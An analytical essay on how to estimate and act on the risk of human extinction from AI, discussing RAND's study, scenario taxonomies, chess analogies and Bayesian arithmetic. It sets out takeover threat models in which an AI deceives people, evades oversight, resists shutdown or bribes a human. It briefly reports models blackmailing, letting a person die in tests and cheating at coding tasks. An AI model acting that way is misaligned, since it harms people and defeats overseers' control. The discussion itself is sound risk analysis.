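Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should ignore these estimates. They call them "feelings dressed up as numbers" because extinction from AI has neither a good reference class nor a reliable theory like the one astronomers use for asteroids. In the tournament, the 75th-percentile estimate among the AI experts was 12%, at least 100 times a low estimate among the superforecasters.

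They also argue that a good track record cannot show that someone is right about very rare events. Imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. Showing which was better would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

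This example proves less than Narayanan and Kapoor conclude, because a tester could judge a forecaster on rare events alone. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 500 unrelated disasters and none of them happens. If the forecasts were right, the chance of seeing no disasters would be only 0.7%, so the tester would have good evidence that the forecaster had exaggerated the risks. However, a forecaster who passed this test on dam failures and plane crashes might still be wrong about extinction, so the lack of a reference class remains a serious problem.

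Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give a number still rely on one. A government that does nothing about a danger is treating it as small, and "negligible" is as vague as Cowen's "distant possibility". Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say a 15% chance of doom is about a thousand times too high to call optimistic, which implies that they would call an estimate optimistic only if it were about 0.015% or lower.

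One reader of their essay objected, much as Alexander did to Cowen, that uncertainty works in both directions, so they cannot be confident in their view that restricting AI is unnecessary and would probably make the danger worse. They answer part of this objection by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That principle concerns what governments may do and does not make the risk smaller.

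Another reader pointed out that forecasters often don't specify how they expect people to respond to the danger. If astronomers were certain that somebody would deflect an approaching asteroid, they could put the risk of an impact near zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection mission for that reason. Likewise, if a forecaster puts a risk at 1% because they expect strict regulation, that figure is not evidence that regulation is unnecessary.

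A rough estimate of extinction risk is useful if it comes with its range and assumptions. If a policy makes sense whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%, a government does not need to know which figure is right. If the policy makes sense only at 10%, its supporters have to explain why they chose that figure.

### Expected loss

People also need a rule for acting on the estimate. A good test of any such rule is whether a crank could exploit it. For example, a man might demand that a town demolish its clock tower, claiming that the chimes will one day destroy the world.

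The most common rule is to multiply each possible loss by its probability and compare the result with the cost of preventing it. With about 8.3 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,300 expected deaths. A measure that halved this risk would save an expected 4,150 lives, which would justify considerable expense.

Kent used this rule to criticise the safety case for the Brookhaven collider. One team put the upper limit on the risk at two in a hundred million over ten years, which allowed up to 120 expected deaths. Another team's most cautious limit allowed up to 60,000. In an early draft, the second team said a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but they removed the remark after Kent complained. These figures are upper limits, not estimates, and both teams also had theoretical reasons to think the true risk was far lower.

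If the man with the clock tower has a one in a trillion chance of being right, the expected loss among people alive today is less than one hundredth of a death, so the town can ignore him. But extinction would also prevent future generations from living. If a quadrillion people might otherwise be born, the same probability amounts to 1,000 expected lives lost, and the town apparently has to remove the tower. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal damnation outweighs everything else.

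Ord and colleagues partly answer this by considering the worry that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Since nobody can suggest how this would happen, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out. Likewise, demolishing the tower could just as easily end the world.

The man could invent a mechanism, perhaps involving resonance in the Earth's crust, but his story is not evidence for either danger if he could have invented an equally good one for demolishing the tower. The false-find rate applies here too, and it gives the town a reason to treat him differently from the physicists at Brookhaven, whose worry followed from a theory they could check.

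### A threshold

A simpler rule is to ignore any risk below a fixed level. Compton's three in a million, if he really used it, was such a threshold. With the population of 1945, it would have meant accepting about 7,000 expected deaths. Kent calculates that a threshold for catastrophe consistent with official limits on radiation would be far stricter, about one in a quadrillion per year, even without counting future generations.

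A threshold easily handles the clock tower case if someone has already decided that the man's claim falls below it. That decision requires a prior, so the threshold leaves the hardest part of the problem unsolved.

It also allows many small risks to add up to a large one. A thousand experiments, each with slightly less than a one in a million chance of disaster, together have almost a 0.1% chance of causing one. Kent found that the first team had made a version of this mistake when they wrote that their limit made the collider safe to run for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as the limit, two in a hundred million per decade, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be 63%.

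The strictest thresholds may be impossible to meet. If a safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, it can show that the risk is below one in a quadrillion only if the chance of disaster would be below one in a trillion even with the flaw. Hardly anyone could defend that number for a new technology. In practice, such a threshold would forbid anything that could plausibly cause extinction, unless several independent arguments ruled that out.

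### Precaution against ruin

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) proposes a rule that does not require a probability: nobody should take an action suspected of risking severe worldwide harm without near-certainty that it is safe. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to act, the opposite of where Narayanan and Kapoor put it.

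Taleb and colleagues apply the strict rule only to ruin, meaning harm that would be both global and irreversible. Unlike a smaller loss, ruin leaves no chance to recover, just as a gambler who has lost everything cannot keep playing. They argue that small risks of ruin add up, as the yearly risk of a flood does over the length of a mortgage, until ruin is almost certain.

They also think that doubts about a scientific model should make people more cautious. If the model predicts survival, greater uncertainty means that more of the possible outcomes are ruinous. Cowen draws nearly the opposite conclusion from uncertainty about AI.

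Taleb and colleagues reject the common objection that precaution would stop people from crossing the road, because a pedestrian's death does not kill everyone else. Similarly, they argue that society need not guard against the Loch Ness monster, which could harm only visitors to the loch. They also dismiss the fear that scratching one's nose might set off a global disaster, because nature has survived trillions of disturbances of that size.

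These replies answer the clock tower example, since bells have rung for centuries without catastrophe. They work less well if the man says instead that a new kind of battery will destroy the world, because the claimed harm is global and the battery has no long record of safety. The rule then depends on what counts as a reasonable suspicion, which requires at least a rough judgment of probability. Taleb and colleagues' own example shows how much is left to judgment. They would severely restrict genetically modified crops, whose genes can spread, but would allow nuclear power on a small scale.

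Treating ruin as infinitely bad also gives no way to choose between two options that both risk it. Refusing a technology may carry some risk of ruin, for instance if the technology could have stopped a pandemic or an asteroid. The expected harm is then infinite whether we accept the technology or refuse it. Taleb and colleagues generally prefer removing a source of danger to adding a remedy, which is sensible advice, but someone still has to compare the two probabilities.

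The argument about accumulation also assumes that the risk does not fall fast enough, as people learn, to keep the total small. If the first use of a technology carried a 1 in 10,000 risk and each later use half the risk of the one before, the total would never exceed 2 in 10,000. The rule is therefore strongest for actions that people will repeat without learning how to make them safer.

### Cheap steps while the question is open

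Many responses to an uncertain risk cost little enough to be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose restricting AI, still want governments to adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The reader who said that uncertainty works in both directions added that such policies should also help if the risk is high.

When a review warns that an experiment may be dangerous, the obvious response is to postpone it for further study. If 1% of 10,000 proposed experiments are dangerous, a review that flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the others would flag 80 dangerous experiments and 495 harmless ones. Postponing only those would stop four fifths of the dangerous experiments while delaying fewer than 6% of all experiments. About 0.2% of the experiments that went ahead would still be dangerous, which is far too many if the danger is extinction,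 so the review would need to be much better or be followed by a second, independent one.

Ord and colleagues suggest ways to improve such a review. Other people should repeat the calculations, preferably with a different model, as the Livermore physicists did for Castle Bravo. If the theory behind an estimate also predicts smaller accidents, reviewers can check whether those happen as often as predicted. One team can try to assess the risk objectively while another tries to show that the danger is real, and each can then criticise the other's work. Kent adds that the organisers should agree on an acceptable risk before they know the estimate, and should include experts who have no stake in the project.

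The effort spent investigating a danger should be proportional to the evidence for it. The clock tower deserves a minute's thought, and the battery perhaps an afternoon's discussion with a chemist. A danger that survives serious criticism from several fields deserves a standing research programme.

Monitoring is worthwhile when a danger would give some warning, as ozone loss did at Halley Bay. It helps to decide in advance which measurement would trigger a stronger response, since people who have invested in a project can usually find a reason to wait for more data. But monitoring is little protection against a disaster that would happen faster than anyone could respond. People have to check for that kind of danger before the first full-scale trial, as physicists did when some feared that an atomic bomb would ignite the air.

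## A worked case: extinction caused by AI

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study from the RAND Corporation, an American institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, is a good case for trying out the method. The researchers began as sceptics and published their reasons for accepting or rejecting each route from AI to extinction. Most people who look for such a route and fail to find one don't record how they looked.

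### What RAND's team looked for and found

Michael Vermeer, the scientist who led the study, describes it in Scientific American. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because they thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They then tried to disprove this. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, and they asked whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try.

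They examined three routes and reached a different verdict on each.

- **Nuclear war:** The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.
- **Engineered disease:** The team could not rule this out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The main obstacle would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves.
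- **Deliberate heating of the planet:** Carbon dioxide would not be enough, but the team concluded that more potent industrial gases could make the Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes their verdict that this was "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis".

To succeed, they concluded, an AI would need all four of these:

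1. the objective of causing human extinction;
2. control over key physical systems, such as weapons or factories;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not notice in time;
4. the ability to keep going after the people who maintain it have died.

Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. On whether AI will one day kill everyone, he writes that "it is not absurd to say it could". The three sceptics searched at length and found two plausible scenarios but no conclusive threat, and they finished less certain than they had begun.

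However, the heating scenario is weaker evidence about AI than it looks. The team admitted it was unclear how AI would help cause it, and a sufficiently powerful and malicious government might follow the same route. They found a way for somebody to destroy humanity, and they might have found it whatever technology they had set out to study.

Vermeer opposes halting AI development as a precaution. He says that a shutdown makes sense only if people don't care much about the benefits of AI. That overstates the case, because someone can value new medicines highly and still think they aren't worth a 10% chance of extinction. The team doubted that risk estimates were much use to policymakers, and recommended measures that would help however large the risk is: fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most dangerous gases, better pandemic surveillance, and research on AI safety.

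### Does an AI have to kill everyone to win?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to draw attention to extinction risks, replied that RAND's team had missed the most important route. An AI could take control without killing everybody, then cause extinction by any method, over centuries if necessary. The group argued that an advanced AI would have no reason to confine itself to the three methods RAND studied, and that conquerors seldom win by killing everybody. The Netherlands, for example, had nine million people when it surrendered in May 1940, after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam.

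The Rotterdam figure is too low because it counts only deaths from the bombing, which came on the fifth day of an invasion that also killed about two thousand Dutch soldiers. Including them nearly triples the figure, but it is still tiny.

Some readers were not convinced. One wanted a concrete example of a strategy that RAND's team had overlooked, since that was the obvious way to refute RAND and even a very clever AI would have a limited set of tools. The same reader argued that the group had changed the question, because RAND's team had deliberately considered only extinction, and humans losing control of the world does not make nuclear weapons any better at killing all of them. The group answered that whoever controls a population can order one part of it to kill another, as the perpetrators of past genocides did with simple weapons.

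This answer identifies a gap in RAND's search. A takeover that comes first would remove many of the obstacles the team relied on, including the authorities who might notice and intervene. A historian or a political scientist might have suggested this scenario. But people could survive a takeover, as most Dutch people survived the German occupation, partly because Germany had uses for a working country. For extinction to follow, an AI in control would still need to have a reason to get rid of people, or at least no reason to keep them alive, so RAND's first condition still applies in a weaker form.

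### Better lists of scenarios

One way to avoid such gaps is to divide up the possibilities before inventing stories. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) does this for events in which AI helps to kill all or almost all humans. It sorts these events by who intended the killing, which may be nobody, a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals, or an AI. Every possible event fits at least one of these categories, and the paper includes a story for each to answer people who ask how it could happen.

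In the scenario where nobody intends harm, robots gain legal rights, take over most jobs and eventually outvote humans. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and most of the remaining people starve. RAND had concluded that extinction was implausible unless somebody intended it, but had looked only at nuclear weapons, disease and global heating. The requirement of intent may not apply to a slow loss of land and income.

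Critch and Tsimerman's categories cover every way AI could cause extinction, but they don't show how it would happen, and the scenarios are only examples. Each scenario is less likely than the category it illustrates because it requires many steps. In the one where an AI intends to kill, for example, a program that runs social media sends a robot with a bag of cash to bribe an employee of another company, obtains the code of a more capable system, and wins a world war with the help of human supporters.

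Most of the stories also don't end in extinction. War between automated armies kills "almost all humans", and a conflict between robotics companies and governments kills most people. Only the story of the intentionally murderous AI clearly ends with nobody left. RAND's team would have rejected the others, since a few thousand survivors might be enough for humanity to recover.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. They propose separating the people who invent scenarios from the people who judge them. Writers would describe possible disasters in detail, insurance underwriters would independently estimate how likely and how costly each one is, and the two groups would repeat the process. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism.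 The government has required them to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb at a specific street corner in Atlanta.

The model begins with a formula that insurers use for total losses:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of disasters up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. Suppose there is one AI accident a year, costing $1 billion, and a disaster that people have only imagined has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $500 billion. Someone who relies only on history would expect a loss of $1 billion a year. Including the imagined disaster raises the expected loss to $6 billion, which still leaves out disasters that nobody has imagined.

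Separating the two jobs makes sense because people who have just worked out how something could happen tend to find it more likely. The separation could lower estimates as well as raise them, since a vague fear may seem less probable once an underwriter has a detailed scenario to assess. But underwriters learn from claims, and there would be none after human extinction. They could still get better at judging the smaller disasters that might come first.

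Nielsen doubts that stories will settle the argument. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he works through a scenario in which a doomsday cult asks a superhuman AI for a biological weapon, but says he does not intend it to convince anyone. A sceptic can object to one step and, once the storyteller repairs it, object to another. Readers who are not biologists cannot easily tell who is right. Many people also find it implausible that an AI would escape human control, and then dismiss every other way AI could lead to extinction.

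By contrast, extra detail made an event seem more likely in the experiments on the conjunction fallacy. The difference may be that forecasters use the details to imagine the outcome, while sceptics look for a detail to dispute.

Nielsen himself worries that a superhuman AI would speed up the discovery of cheap ways to cause enormous destruction, if such ways exist, and that people might use them even if every AI obeyed its owner. Humans can supply the murderous objective on RAND's list. Some leaders of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s, though the cult's attacks killed dozens of people, far fewer than those leaders intended. Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply is that institutions will respond to such dangers as they appear. Institutions have usually done so, but he fears that AI will improve too quickly for them to keep up.

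### Predicting defeat without predicting the moves

The lack of a convincing scenario would matter less if one could predict the outcome without predicting the steps. In Read the Sequences' *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argues that this is often possible. He could not predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, but could confidently predict that Kasparov would beat an ordinary grandmaster. Likewise, when a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he cannot predict a single turn but knows where they will end up. He and Soares called a chapter of their 2025 book "We'd Lose", and the online *Resources for Chapter 6* adds that trying to contain superintelligent AIs, or to keep up with them, would be "a dicey affair".

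Applied to extinction, the argument goes roughly like this.

1. People will build an AI far more capable than they are.
2. It will want something that is incompatible with human survival.
3. Its starting position will be good enough for a far more capable player to win.
4. Therefore it will win and humans will die out, even if nobody can say how.

Yudkowsky says he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan well enough to get there and knows the city. In chess, the rules settle what both players want. Nobody knows what a future AI will want, so most of the dispute is about step 2. Critics of the analogy also ask why all humans should count as one player and all AIs as the other, and whether "winning" means killing the loser or merely becoming richer.

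Chess also provides some evidence about step 3. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing the chess program Stockfish with some of its pieces removed. His rating was about 1100, so his chance of winning an equal game was perhaps one in a million.

| Stockfish played without | Games titotal won |
|---|---|
| a knight | none |
| a rook | about 2% |
| two bishops | about 50% |
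| its queen | about 90% |

Skill could make up for a missing knight but not a missing queen. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* calculates a similar result. The chess program AlphaZero is rated about 3500, and losing its queen should lower its rating by about 2,000 points. A grandmaster rated 2500 would then be 1,000 points ahead and have an expected score of more than 99% under the standard rating formula.

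*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, however, points out that Stockfish beats every human even though it misjudges some positions that a beginner can see are drawn. So an AI would not have to be better than people at everything to defeat them. Another objection to titotal's experiment is that Stockfish's developers never trained it to start a game without its queen, so a more general intelligence might cope better with a handicap.

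Humans now have nearly all the pieces, including the power stations, factories and armies, which makes a sudden defeat less likely than the analogy with Kasparov suggests. But companies and governments may well hand real assets to AI in the hope of more efficient management, as they do in several of Critch and Tsimerman's stories. Chess players have no such reason to give up their pieces. An AI could also pretend to be on the humans' side, which a chess opponent cannot do.

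### Should the theory predict anything earlier?

Critics want people who forecast extinction to predict something that would happen first, even if the individual steps are unpredictable. Defenders reply that endpoints are sometimes easier to foresee than the steps towards them. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say in which minute it will decay, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour. Similarly, climate scientists can say something about the climate in 2100 without knowing next month's weather.

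These examples also support the critics. A scientist who forecasts the climate of 2100 also forecasts the climate of 2040 and 2070, and a physicist who knows the atom's half-life can predict about how many of a million such atoms will decay in the next minute. A forecaster can reasonably not know the intermediate details, but a theory good enough to justify near-certainty about the final outcome should usually predict something that people can check beforehand.

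Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, a company whose work critics say will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about the AI systems that come before a murderous superintelligence, not for an example of one, which would be an absurd demand. They think Yudkowsky and Soares instead offer parables and explain each new observation only afterwards.

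The book's online appendix lists evidence from existing systems, including a model that resorted to blackmail, models that chose to let a person die in an invented test, and one that regularly cheated at programming tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares think we should expect such behaviour if AIs develop strange drives of their own. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and cheating are thoroughly human, and that models rarely behave this way. They compare suspecting friendly AIs of hiding their motives to suspecting a colleague who brings biscuits to the office of planning to poison everyone.

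The more strongly a theory of AI danger predicts unfriendly behaviour, the more friendly behaviour should reassure people. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI has dangerous goals. If a dangerous AI would act friendly 90% of the time and a harmless one 95% of the time, seeing it act friendly lowers the estimate only to 9.5%. If a dangerous AI would act friendly only 10% of the time, the estimate falls to 1.2%. Yudkowsky and Soares hold something like the first view, because developers train AIs to sound friendly whatever goals the AIs have. Friendly chatbots therefore can neither refute nor support their theory.

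Other readers objected that logical arguments also count, not just experiments. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, and when researchers produce an early version in a laboratory, sceptics dismiss it as artificial. The complaint also applies to optimists, because if two people expect the same things from AI until it becomes more powerful than humanity, nothing that happens before then can show which of them is right. That is a good reason for both to avoid being very confident.

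Barnett and colleagues are more persuasive when they question whether there will be a sharp line between AIs too weak to do harm and AIs too strong to stop. Their example of something in between is Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. If AIs pass through that middle range slowly, engineers can find faults and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if people were trying to enslave dragons, it would not matter how quickly the dragons grew up. The dragons could wait until they were strong enough to resist, but this assumes that they would behave well in the meantime and that nobody could find out what they were planning.

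*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers and found many bold claims with little support. It argues that nobody can prove or disprove the futures these papers describe, only judge how plausible they are. That is true of extinction itself, but people can check some of its preconditions.

### RAND's four capabilities in 2026

RAND's list is useful for this, because Vermeer and his colleagues published it before most of the evidence below.

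| Capability | State of the evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Objective of extinction | No sign of it in released systems, but a person could supply it |
| Control of physical systems | Partial and growing |
| Persuasion and concealment | Present to some degree |
| Survival without human maintenance | Absent |

The evidence is clearest for deception. Vermeer said in 2025 that developers had already observed AI with a capacity for scheming. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports later cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own. These agents did not set out to kill everyone, and experts generally agree that today's chatbots are not plotting to end the world. But these cases make it harder to argue that an AI would never act against its users' interests.

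On physical control, a separate RAND paper warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries", though it also predicts that the benefits of robots will outweigh the risks in most settings. The last capability is the furthest off, because power stations, chip factories and data centres still need human workers. RAND's team thought that the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down if a large part of the population died.

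Axios also reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged the AI systems of the time incapable of making humanity lose control. They would first have to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. AI has improved since then.

If each of the four capabilities had a 50% chance of appearing this century, and they were independent, the chance of all four appearing would be about 6%. But a very capable AI might gain control of machines, deceive people and learn to maintain itself for the same reason, that it was good at most things. If those three always came together, and the fourth was independent of them, the chance of all four would be 50% times 50%, or 25%. Neither figure is the chance of extinction, because an AI with all four capabilities could still fail to cause it.

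### Which number drives the disagreement

Public estimates of the danger from AI vary widely. In September 2026 Axios listed figures of 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 10–25% from Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, about 20% from Elon Musk, and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, another prominent AI scientist, called the danger much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of these estimates cover only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Hinton said that anybody who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

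Philosophers have tried to derive an estimate by considering how humanity might survive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways:

- scientists never manage to build extremely powerful AI;
- governments ban it;
- it has goals that leave humans alone;
- people reliably detect and disable any AI that wants to destroy them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Someone who gives each a 90% chance of working if the earlier ones have failed gets a 0.01% chance of destruction (0.1 to the fourth power). At 50% each, the chance of destruction is 6.25%, and at 10% each, it is about 66%. Moderate-looking disagreements about each step can therefore produce a 6,561-fold difference in the estimated chance of destruction.

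Cappelen and colleagues think AI has at least a 5% chance of destroying humanity, because each way of surviving faces serious difficulties. The figure covers several thousand years, and they count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction, so the chance of extinction this century should be lower. The figure also depends on how they divide up the possibilities. Adding a fifth way to survive, with a 50% chance of working, would cut their moderate estimate from 6.25% to about 3%. They acknowledge that there may be other ways to survive, but doubt that including them would justify strong optimism.

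Figures like these can serve as priors, though only roughly, because people who publish an estimate have usually considered some scenarios already. Suppose an optimist starts at 0.1% and a pessimist at 20%, and both learn that a careful search has found no plausible route to extinction. They may also disagree about the search. The optimist might give it a detection rate, *d*, of 0.6 and a false-find rate, *f*, of 0.1. The pessimist, who expects a superhuman AI to do things that no searcher would think of, might put *d* at 0.1 and *f* at 0.05. A failed search multiplies the odds by (1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *f*), which gives these results:

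| Prior | With the optimist's *d* and *f* | With the pessimist's *d* and *f* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.09% |
| 20% | 10% | 19% |

The answer varies by a factor of about two across a row, because of the disagreement about the search, and by a factor of about 200 down a column, because of the disagreement about the prior. If the pessimist accepted the optimist's *f* of 0.1, the search would need a *d* of 99.6% to bring the pessimist's estimate down to the optimist's prior of 0.1%. RAND's team could not claim anything close to that, because it left out a route that begins with a takeover.

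Their study is arguably a successful search, though, because it produced two plausible scenarios. A success multiplies the odds by *d* ÷ *f*, so *f* becomes more important. With a *d* of 0.8 and an *f* of 0.1, the optimist's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 0.8% and the pessimist's from 20% to 67%. With an *f* of 0.6, they would rise only to 0.13% and 25%. The higher *f* seems more accurate for the heating scenario, since that scenario hardly depends on AI.

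Even this sixfold dispute over the odds is small compared with the gap between the priors, whose odds differ about 250-fold. The optimist and the pessimist could argue at length about whether a particular scenario is plausible and still remain far apart. They would learn more from each other's reasons for expecting, or not expecting, that people will build an AI much more capable than themselves, that it will have goals hostile to human survival, and that nobody will notice in time to stop it.
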